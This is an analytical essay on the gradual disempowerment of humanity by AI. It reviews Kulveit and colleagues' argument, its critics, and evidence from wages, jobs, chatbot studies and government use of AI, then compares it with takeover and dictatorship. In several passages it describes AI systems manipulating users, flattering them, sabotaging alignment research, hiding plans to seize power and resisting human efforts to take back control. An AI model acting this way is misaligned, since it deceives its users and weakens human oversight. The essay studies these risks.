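Ideas have always needed people to spread them. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand followers in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence on people has kept human cultures broadly compatible with human survival, because groups with very harmful beliefs tended to shrink or lose out to others. AI systems could invent and spread enormous numbers of ideas, even if the people who adopted them did badly.

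Imagine a company that trains AI companions to keep their users talking. The most successful versions encourage the belief that human friends are unreliable, although nobody designed them to. Users repeat this belief online, and other AI systems turn it into popular songs and videos because it attracts attention. Writers who disagree can't produce enough to compete. After some years, many voters think switching off a companion is cruel and support a law against it. The company earned money from attention before it used AI, whether or not the attention was good for anyone, and AI has made it much better at this.

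*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* calls the point about cultural evolution great but doubts that it leads to disaster. It argues that as long as people have most of the money, they will decide which songs and companions succeed. People who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. Very few will be attracted to a culture that promotes human extinction, because people have strong instincts against dying.

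People do correct their habits in this way, but it can take them a long time. In the United States, the share of adults who smoked took about forty years to halve after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking. AI could change a culture several times in that period. It could also help people escape manipulation, as Carl Shulman points out in the comments on Christiano's essay. He expects people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to make better-aligned AI, and to undo much of the damage from websites that maximise clicks. If they have lost the power to do that, he thinks they will lose nearly all control over the future. Either way, he doubts that a partly misaligned society would last long.

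### The state

Suppose a country gets most of its tax revenue from a few AI companies. The government can afford either a power line to a new data centre or a hospital in a town where few people have jobs. In the past the hospital would have kept taxpayers healthy, but now only the data centre will bring in revenue. Ministers choose the power line. AI systems produce the forecasts that justify the decision and draft the planning law that permits it. People in the town block the road in protest, but too few of them have jobs for a strike to have much effect, and the government's automated security forces will not refuse an order to clear the road. The town can help vote the government out, but the next one will depend on the same companies for revenue.

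Democracies today would often build the hospital anyway, just as they spend heavily on pensioners, who vote in large numbers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, relies on voters' influence to answer the gradual disempowerment argument. It points out that the profits of automation have to go somewhere, that governments can redistribute them, and that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI.

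These powers are important, and automation doesn't directly abolish them. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about why governments respect them. Strikes, mass protests and disobedient soldiers have often forced governments that ignored elections to back down. If AI made all three ineffective, voters would depend much more on the goodwill of officials and on courts that could still enforce the law. Countries with strong courts and a long habit of obeying them would probably stay democratic for longer than others.

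*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that states might neglect citizens whose work they don't need, but notes that presidents, senior officials and the heads of AI companies would still be in charge. They would keep their formal powers and could order AI systems to serve them. The essay calls this a gradual concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of all humans.

### How one loss could speed up the others

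The stories about the furniture company, the companions and the hospital could all happen in the same country. A law that protects AI companions could lead to one that lets AI systems own property. AI-run companies could then keep more of what they earned and spend some of it on lobbying. A government that depended on taxes from those companies would hesitate to regulate them, and the companies that make AI companions would become even freer to shape what voters believe.

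Because of these connections, people might also be unable to use one system to repair another. Today, voters who dislike what companies do can ask the state to regulate them, and journalists can expose a state that refuses. If companies, newspapers and the state all relied on similar AI systems and responded to similar incentives, people would have fewer independent institutions to turn to.

The same connections can also work in people's favour. Mass unemployment could turn voters against AI companies, and a new government could break those companies up, which would weaken their influence over the next election. Losses in one part of society may spread or provoke a correction elsewhere, depending on how people respond.

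### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticises the gradual scenario in detail from a sociological perspective. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and none that would slow or reverse it. In his view, they treat people as onlookers while technology changes society, and leave very little room for conflict or collective action. He thinks a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely because disruptive technologies have repeatedly led to organised resistance. For example, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

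Jedlička sees signs of similar resistance to AI. Campaigners have gone on hunger strike, programmers have tried to sabotage AI training by poisoning the data, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. He adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines replaced.

Jedlička also expects some people to fight for AI. Employees of AI companies and their suppliers would have good reason to defend the industry, and people who had become attached to AI systems might join them. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak and treated them as a source of safety when their mothers were away. Other people would resent machines that seemed to limit their freedom. This could lead to a long political conflict, which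 could turn out differently in the European Union, with its strong protections for workers, than in China or the United States.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people cause because they expect extremely advanced AI. It could happen before anyone has built such AI, and it could change how companies develop AI or stop them from developing it. If many people believed a prediction that AI would disempower humans, their reaction could therefore help prevent that outcome.

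This criticism convincingly identifies what is missing from the scenario, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The British government sent thousands of troops against the machine-breakers and made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the factories kept their machines. British workers did much better later in the century, when they formed unions and went on strike against employers who needed them. The screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 while the studios still needed their scripts. If implicit control matters as much as Kulveit and colleagues believe, people have the best chance of resisting before AI can replace them, but most of them may not see a reason to resist that early.

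Jedlička accepts much of this. He says that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest began. He also does not rule out disempowerment. His argument is a good reason to lower the probability of a quiet global decline, but much of the probability removed should go to violent conflict and dictatorship as well as successful reform.

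### AI that works for individuals

People might resist losing power earlier and more effectively if each of them had a capable AI assistant that served only them. They could ask it whether current trends would leave them powerless and what to do about it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* applies this argument to the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies. They would have truthful, superintelligent advisers and a strong wish to keep their power, so it is hard to see why they would let themselves lose it. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

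The paper replies that companies and governments, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems and will align them with their own aims. Even powerful people often serve the institutions they lead. A chief executive who put the public ahead of growth might soon lose the job, and a prime minister has to protect the state against its rivals. An AI assistant might truthfully tell someone that only radical government reform could restore their influence, then refuse to help them campaign for it because its overseers prohibit anything that could destabilise the state.

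This reply is strong when applied to ordinary people, who may have to use whatever assistants companies sell, but it is less convincing for owners and rulers. A company's shareholders can replace its board, and they would have strong reason to do so if their own advisers warned that they were about to lose control of the company.

Customers may also prefer assistants that don't warn them. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes a world with about twenty leading AI companies, where people like AI that flatters them and approves of their actions. Companies stop selling more candid systems because those systems make them look bad, and governments want advice that justifies competing harder. The few people who still listen to warnings control too little money to change anything. The author found this story more convincing than expected but still thinks it unlikely, because AI has to be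 accurate wherever users can check it, and companies could keep truthful models for their own use.

A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper argues that an AI that follows people's preferences won't give them wisdom they lack. People often want things that conflict, such as a secure future and an easy life now. An assistant that respects someone's wish not to question a cherished belief is doing what that person wants, even if the belief eventually ruins them.

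Corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its operators and lets them shut it down, would solve only part of the problem. The systems would not resist a change of course, but a corrigible system at a bank takes correction from the bank, so customers who object would still have to persuade the bank or a regulator. Someone also has to notice that the system needs correcting. An AI could help by pushing people towards wiser choices, but it would then be influencing the people who are supposed to control it.

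Much of this disagreement is about a middle level of alignment, at which AI systems don't seek power but don't fully serve people either. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that this level may not last. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times faster than a human, could spend years on alignment research while people were still gradually losing power. If they succeeded, much of the danger would be gone, and if they failed because they were sabotaging the work, the problem would be an AI takeover. They could also fail without sabotage, because alignment might get harder as AI systems become more capable, or because people might spend too little on it when imperfect systems already sell well.

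### Whether competition punishes human control

Most of the argument depends on the assumption that anyone who keeps humans in charge will lose to somebody who doesn't. This is clearly true if humans have to approve every decision, because a company that waits a week for a committee can't compete with one whose AI managers decide in seconds.

But people can keep control without making every decision. A country could let AI run its businesses at full speed while humans kept the power to replace the managers and decide how to spend the profits. If the AI were well aligned, this might take almost no extra time or money. If it weren't, the country would have to spend both on making it safer, and the result would depend on whether it had to do this once or keep doing it forever.

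In an example with invented numbers, two countries start with economies of equal size. The reckless one grows by 10% a year, and keeping humans in charge reduces the other's growth to 8%. After t years, the cautious country's share of their combined output is

share = 1 / (1 + (1.10 / 1.08)ᵗ)

The cautious country's share falls from a half to 29% after 50 years, 14% after 100 and 2.5% after 200. If it instead took a one-time loss of 20% of its output while it solved the alignment problem, and then grew as fast as its rival, it would keep a 44% share permanently. A small but permanent reduction in growth can therefore shrink a country's share far more than a large one-time loss of output.

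Nobody knows whether Kulveit and colleagues or their critics are closer to the truth. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on caution being a lasting burden, which it could be if each new generation of AI required expensive checks that a less careful rival could skip. The critics expect something closer to a one-time burden, because well-aligned AI can help align its successors. Even a lasting burden would only weaken the cautious country's relative position, unless its rival used the advantage to attack it or take resources it needed.

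The competitors could also agree to limit the competition. Governments can regulate companies, and few states are close to leading in AI. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by cheating in any one round, but both can do better by cooperating if they expect to meet again and can punish cheating.

Cooperation requires each side to know what the other is doing, and the same essay explains why this might be hard. One country's AI might have to inspect all the data and code used to build another country's AI to confirm that the other AI would keep a promise. The second country would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass secrets home. Each side would need to trust the other's inspector before it could check whether the other side was trustworthy. AI might help solve this problem, but nobody can assume it will.

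### Whether the loss could be permanent

Even if people lost most of their influence, they might get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki note that depending on AI does not necessarily disempower people, and that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it.

A gradual loss of power gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that this makes it less worrying than a coup or an AI takeover, because people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and will have more capable AI to help them. That helps only if they recognise the problem while they can still act on it, and Christiano expects that there will be no obvious moment of failure to alert them.

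In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explains why people might be unable to reverse the change later. He imagines that people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. By then, nearly all of the "people" doing anything in the world would be AI systems that did not want to return to the old arrangement.

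Having no alternative to AI would make a reversal very difficult, but difficulty alone rarely makes something permanent. A country that had forgotten how to run its courts without AI could train judges again over a few decades if it was willing to put up with bad ones in the meantime. It could not do this if AI systems, or the people who controlled them, prevented it by force. The gradual argument therefore depends on one of the other threat models at its last step. If the AI systems resist, the final stage resembles an AI takeover, and if the people who control them resist, it resembles a permanent dictatorship.

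The loss could become permanent without force if people stopped wanting their influence back. Matthew Barnett points out in a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper that the aristocracy lost influence as a result of the Industrial Revolution, and that few people regard this as a bad thing. If most people came to see human control as a similarly outdated privilege, they might never try to restore it. The essay on the Alignment Forum includes a similar change of belief in its most favourable version of the argument. Its author doubts that opinions would change so much, partly because radical cultural change often happens when an older generation dies, and people with advanced AI might live much longer.

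### The weakest premises

The argument depends most on the claim about implicit control, because without it automation would leave voters and consumers about as powerful as they are now. The evidence for this claim is moderate. Strikes, conscription and oil wealth suggest that governments treat people better when they need their cooperation, but studies of oil have had mixed results, and established democracies seem more resilient than the theory would predict.

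Two other assumptions matter almost as much and have far less support. One is that keeping humans in charge will always be a disadvantage, even for people who have well-aligned AI and strongly want to stay in power. If this is false, a small group of people would probably keep control while everyone else lost it. The other is that nobody could reverse the loss. There is no historical evidence for this, and no complete explanation of it that leaves out both force and a very large change in what people want.

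## Evidence on whether people are losing influence to AI

If people are gradually losing power to AI, there should be signs of it long before the loss becomes permanent. Wider use of AI isn't one of them. About 41% of American workers used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) at work in November 2025, and 18% of American firms used AI that winter, according to survey figures in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026). But an accountant who uses AI to finish a report faster, and who ignores its bad suggestions, hasn't lost any influence.

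Evidence of lost influence would show that people have become less able to change what happens. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, explicit control has weakened if officials can't overrule an AI system, or if voters object to its decisions and nothing changes. Implicit control has weakened if employers and governments can manage without people's work. Who gained the influence also matters, since income that moves from workers to shareholders still belongs to humans.

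### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. Among American businesses outside farming, it was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau first estimated 53.0% for that quarter, so a change of a few tenths of a point means little. The longer decline is much larger, from an average of 62.4% in the 1980s to 55.5% since 2020 (S&P Global, 2026).

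Workers can get richer while their share of income falls. Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 500 while labour's share drops from 60% to 20%. Total wages rise from 60 to 100, so workers can buy two thirds more than before, but everyone else's income rises from 40 to 400. Workers then have much less economic influence despite being better off, which is relative disempowerment.

The latest American figures show a mild version of this. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that a fall in labour's share of income often raises wages, because automation makes the economy more productive. The paper estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all 12 industrialised countries studied, and that the fall in this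 share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. It also predicts that the shift will cause serious social and political problems.

Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the decline in labour's share of income. Raymond Robertson, a labour economist, told Fortune (2026) that automation was replacing workers and concentrating income. GDN Online, a news site, instead attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes. The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compares the fall since the pandemic with earlier business cycles and finds little new. As in the two previous recessions, the share fell within industries rather than through a shift towards industries that employ few people.

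Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, disputes that workers' share of income has fallen at all since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) points out that the official figure counts taxes on production and imports as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive that money. If a hypothetical country produces 100, pays 5 in import duties and gives workers 60% of the remaining 95, workers receive 57. If duties rise to 8, workers receive 60% of 92, or about 55. The official share falls by almost two points, even though workers and owners still divide their income in the same way. American import duties have risen sharply, and when Prakken excludes taxes on production and imports, the decline since 2022 disappears.

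Prakken's data end in the first quarter of 2026, so they miss the latest falls. But his adjusted measure of labour's share fell by about eight points between 2000 and 2022, before companies had AI systems that could replace many office workers. Labour's share is therefore good evidence that American workers have lost economic influence over the past 25 years, but poor evidence that they have lost it to AI.

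### Jobs that AI can do

Studies of particular occupations come closer to isolating AI's effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations that AI is well suited to, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. More experienced workers in those occupations kept their jobs.

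The 16% fall is relative to employment in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these young people lost their jobs. For example, it would result if employment grew by 10% in other occupations and shrank by about 8% in the exposed ones. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping people do it, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms. Both results make AI a more plausible cause than a general slump in the technology industry.

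Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no effect of AI on recent graduates' unemployment. They used the US government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use might have become wide enough to affect graduates' employment. Recent graduates' unemployment had not jumped from earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

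These findings can both be true, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the payroll records for programmers but isn't unemployed. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) found that firms in France had cut permanent hiring of young people most in the occupations most exposed to AI. But fewer employees were leaving, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many staff as other firms.

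The evidence so far suggests that AI has made it harder for some young people to enter certain professions, without reducing employment much overall. This difficulty could matter more later, because a firm that hires no junior staff now may have no senior staff in 20 years to check its AI systems.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

Wages might give very little warning of a large loss of economic power. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) explain why in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which models an economy as it approaches AI that can do every human task. They treat work as a collection of tasks, from simple to complex, and assume that machines learn to do increasingly complex ones. The tasks depend on one another, so if a machine reads hospital scans instantly but only humans can perform surgery, the hospital can treat more patients and will pay more for surgeons.

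Automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into the tasks that are left. But as owners invest in more machines, more production depends on those tasks, which pushes wages up. Wages can therefore rise as long as investment outpaces automation and people still have enough tasks that machines can't do.

A simple version of the model, for tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, is

Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

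Here Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Each worker earns (Y × (1 − Φ)/L)². When machines can do every task, an extra worker adds only as much output as an extra machine, so output becomes K + L and a worker earns the same as a machine. The example below uses invented numbers, with L fixed at 1 and output and wages both starting at 100.

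| Tasks automated | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 50% | 2 | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| 80% | 10 | 361 | 208 | 38% |
| 90% | 30 | 1,014 | 411 | 27% |
| 100% | 60 | 2,288 | 56 | 2% |

Wages quadruple while machines take over 90% of tasks. When machines take over the last 10%, wages fall to about half their original level, although the economy is more than 20 times its original size. Wages alone would suggest that workers were in their strongest position yet just before they lost nearly all their bargaining power. Labour's share of income falls throughout, so it gives an earlier warning.

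Korinek and Suh do not treat the collapse as inevitable, because wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do. Wages could also fall well before full automation if machines learned new tasks faster than owners could build more machines. Autor and Kausik's optimism about wages fits the upper rows of the table but is no assurance about the last row.

### Individual judgement

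People could also lose influence over their own decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of this so far, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models between 12 and 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic.

They wanted to know how often conversations caused situational disempowerment. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could have such an effect. They looked for three kinds:

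- **Reality distortion:** the AI could give the user false beliefs. Failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion or inventing information is severe.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user asks the AI to decide what is right or wrong. Occasionally asking for its opinion is mild, and relying on it for moral judgements in general is severe.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values. Asking whether to send a message now is mild, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe.

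A small Claude model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as technical questions. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
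| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but AI companies handle a huge number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 each day with severe potential for reality distortion.

Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment (Anthropic's chart shows closer to 9.5%), as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Rates were also higher among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to the AI or dependent on it.

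Claude rarely pushed people into anything. Most of these users asked it for a judgment or a script, and it supplied one. Some asked what to say to a romantic interest, sent Claude's suggested message word for word, and came back for the next one. In cases of reality distortion, the most common problem was that Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

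A few conversations showed signs of actual harm. In about 0.048% of conversations, users adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them, sometimes by ending relationships. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, and some who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice don't always return to tell the chatbot.

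Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users talked more about sensitive subjects over the year, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models. The rates could also have risen because different people were leaving ratings, or because users had become more willing to discuss their problems.

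Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. They gave below-average ratings when they had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret, but those who had adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings. This supports the worry that customers may prefer assistants that flatter them, and companies often use such ratings to train their models. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make such answers much more or less common.

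The study's check of Claude's ratings was easy to pass. Over 95% were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale, a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and because it looks at each conversation separately, it can't show whether people become less independent over months of use.

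The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI has made people's judgement less independent overall. People took bad advice from friends, horoscopes and newspaper columnists before chatbots existed, and someone who asks Claude about a partner might otherwise have asked a friend who was just as quick to take sides.

Experiments can establish cause and effect more clearly, though on a smaller scale. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Participants who had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had moved towards it. A human co-author might have had the same effect, but an AI assistant can help millions of people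 at once.

### Culture

AI now produces a large part of new music, but people seldom listen to it. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, October 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically meaning that someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that rate still holds, people listening to AI music could account for as little as 0.15–0.45% of Deezer's streams.

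Streams are a better measure of AI's influence on listeners than uploads, which show only how much AI produces. Humans still make almost all the music people stream on Deezer. This doesn't prove that listeners prefer human music, because many never come across AI tracks, which Deezer labels and leaves out of its recommendations. In a 2025 survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran for Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people couldn't tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones. AI's share of streams might be considerably higher on a service that promoted AI songs.

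Deezer's policy is an example of human influence, because the company saw a change it didn't want and limited it. It could do this because it can detect AI-generated tracks and has a commercial reason to act. A streaming service that could save money on royalties by promoting AI music would have a reason to do the opposite.

AI can also influence culture through what people say and write. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024), at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, studied academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words characteristic of ChatGPT, such as "delve", much more often after its release. A change in vocabulary is harmless, but if people also pick up opinions this way, figures on AI-made songs and articles would not measure this influence.

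### Government

Officials have begun to delegate some decisions to AI, though the best-known case is more an announcement than a transfer of power. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions about who wins government contracts. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for the system, and the government did not explain what human oversight Diella would have.

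Legislators have used AI to draft laws and speeches. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. But the councillors had read the text and voted for it, and they could repeal it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI systems. He thinks voters may feel better represented at first, because politicians with good AI advice will do their jobs better. If he is right, voters' satisfaction will be a poor test of whether they are losing influence.

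Delegation is more worrying when officials approve an AI system's decisions without properly checking them. In 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting team, used a language model to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that the model read only the beginning of each contract and valued some at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. Staff were supposed to review the list, and the department cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on it.

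The most serious allegation concerns an Israeli AI system called Lavender. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked every target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, humans had the formal power to decide whom to kill but made little use of it.

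An older case from the Netherlands shows how people can lose influence over an automated decision and regain it. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) documents that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. Parents could not find out why the model had picked them, so the decision was very hard to contest. After years of work by lawyers, journalists and members of parliament, the government resigned in January 2021 and promised compensation.

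These cases show that officials sometimes rely on AI more than they should, but not how common this is. They became public because someone objected or boasted, and there could be many others that nobody publicized. There may also be many offices where staff routinely overrule the software, and journalists have little reason to report on those.

### Attempts to build an index

Several researchers want to replace scattered examples with regular measurements. Duvenaud mentioned a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to gather indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society.

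The most detailed proposal covers only culture. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, describes a Cultural Human Influence Index with four parts:

- **Production:** the share of widely consumed works that people mainly created, weighted by how much attention each work gets.
- **Selection:** the share of decisions about what to distribute and promote that people make.
- **Participation:** how much people interact with one another instead of with AI.
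- **Diversity:** how varied the languages, styles and values in AI's output are, compared with those in human culture.

The index is the weighted average of the four scores. Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to set the weights, and regulators to investigate whenever any score drops too far within a year.

Deezer's figures show why the parts need separate scores. Production would score very high because AI music gets so little attention, but selection could score much lower because software chooses many of the songs that streaming services recommend. The overall index depends heavily on a judgement about which parts matter most. Suppose a country scores 98% for production, 30% for selection, 90% for participation and 70% for diversity. With equal weights, its index is 72%. If selection gets 70% of the weight and the others get 10% each, the index is 47%.

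Sahoo's index would also measure AI's role more directly than people's influence. A radio station would score well on selection if its human managers promoted only what advertisers wanted, while a listener who set up her own AI filter to find obscure folk songs would lower the score. Diversity is an even less direct measure, because AI could produce very diverse music even if people had no say over it.

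Sahoo argues that people need such an index because cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing". If AI changes what people want, they may never feel they have lost anything. This is a real possibility, but it makes the theory hard to test, since contented people could be either free or completely captured. To tell the difference, researchers would need evidence of how people's preferences had changed, not only of how satisfied they were.

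### Present losses and permanence

The strongest evidence that people are already losing influence to AI concerns some young workers, a small proportion of chatbot users and people subject to badly supervised government systems. These losses are relative or local, and there is no sign yet that humanity as a whole is losing control of its economy, culture or governments. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mainly about AI that can replace nearly all human work, so the lack of a general loss today is only weak evidence against it.

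The same data are even weaker evidence about whether any loss of influence is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the influence people have now from their chance of keeping or regaining it, and wages, streams and chatbot conversations are evidence about present influence. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers can earn more than ever shortly before their wages collapse, so high pay doesn't show that their position is secure. Nor would a decades-long fall in labour's share show that the loss was permanent, because voters might still be able to tax the owners and divide the money differently.

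Trying to reverse a loss of influence would give better evidence of whether it is permanent. A tax office could work without its AI system for a month to see whether its staff still knew how. Governments could record how often officials overrule AI systems and whether those officials are punished for it. The Dutch parents wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud won because courts, newspapers and parliament did not depend on the tax authority's model.

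## How these outcomes differ from extinction

Extinction, permanent dictatorship and gradual disempowerment could each destroy most of humanity's future, but they would come about in different ways. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, permanent disempowerment and an irreversible collapse of civilisation as separate endpoints, and point out that avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others. For example, even if developers made sure that AI systems never turned on people, a dictator could still use those systems to rule.

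| | Takeover ending in extinction | Permanent dictatorship | Gradual disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts | AI systems with goals nobody intended | One person or a small group, using AI | Many firms, governments and consumers, with no common plan |
| Does AI that obeys its developers prevent it? | Yes | Only if the developers refuse to help | Not by itself |
| How fast it comes | Possibly within days or months, once AI is capable enough | Days for a coup, years to make the regime secure | Probably years or decades |
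| What warning it gives | Perhaps only small incidents | Purges, cancelled elections, automated police | Many signs, none of them decisive |
| Who holds power afterwards | AI systems | The ruler, and later perhaps an AI successor | AI systems, or a few owners and officials |
| What makes it irreversible | Nobody is left | The regime can defeat every challenge | People lack the means, or the wish, to take control back |
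| What evidence exists now | Tests of AI models and incidents involving them | The history of dictatorships and studies of surveillance | Data on wages, jobs and delegation, and the history of oil states |

In a takeover, AI systems act against people. A permanent dictatorship needs a ruler who wants to stay in power and AI that obeys that ruler, because machines can replace soldiers only if they reliably follow orders. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting the result or directing the process, whether the AI systems obey their owners perfectly or only roughly.

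AI that always obeyed its developers would not seize power for itself, but it could still contribute to extinction if people ordered it to help them kill. Bales discusses the possibility that language models could help terrorist groups develop biological weapons they couldn't have made alone. Obedience to developers could also stop a president's coup if the company that built the AI refused to take part, but the company's executives would then have the power that the president wanted. Obedience does little to stop gradual disempowerment, since institutions can replace people with obedient AI too.

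The speeds in the table are guesses. A takeover could happen quickly and the deaths slowly, and Christiano thinks the gradual decline he describes might last only about a year. Warnings are also unreliable. An AI system that planned to seize power would have a reason to hide its plans, so the only warning might be failed attempts by weaker systems. People would notice if a ruler cancelled an election, but plotters could hide military software's loyalty to them until they used it. Gradual disempowerment would leave plenty of evidence, but people could argue for years about what it meant, as economists already do about labour's share of income.

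Only extinction is automatically permanent, so the hardest step differs for each argument. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why no group would survive and adapt, even after a worldwide disaster. Dictatorships have arisen many times, but an argument for permanent dictatorship has to explain why every later attempt to end the regime would fail. An argument for gradual disempowerment has to explain both why people would lose so much influence and why they could not get it back.

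### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) divides existential risks from AI by how the damage occurs. The *decisive* hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event makes it collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little harm but the total may do irreversible damage.

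Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how small problems could have such a large effect. A disturbance begins in one part and grows as it spreads, because each failure puts more strain on other parts. It may eventually push the whole system past a tipping point. For example, one failed power station can black out a region because the remaining stations have to carry its load.

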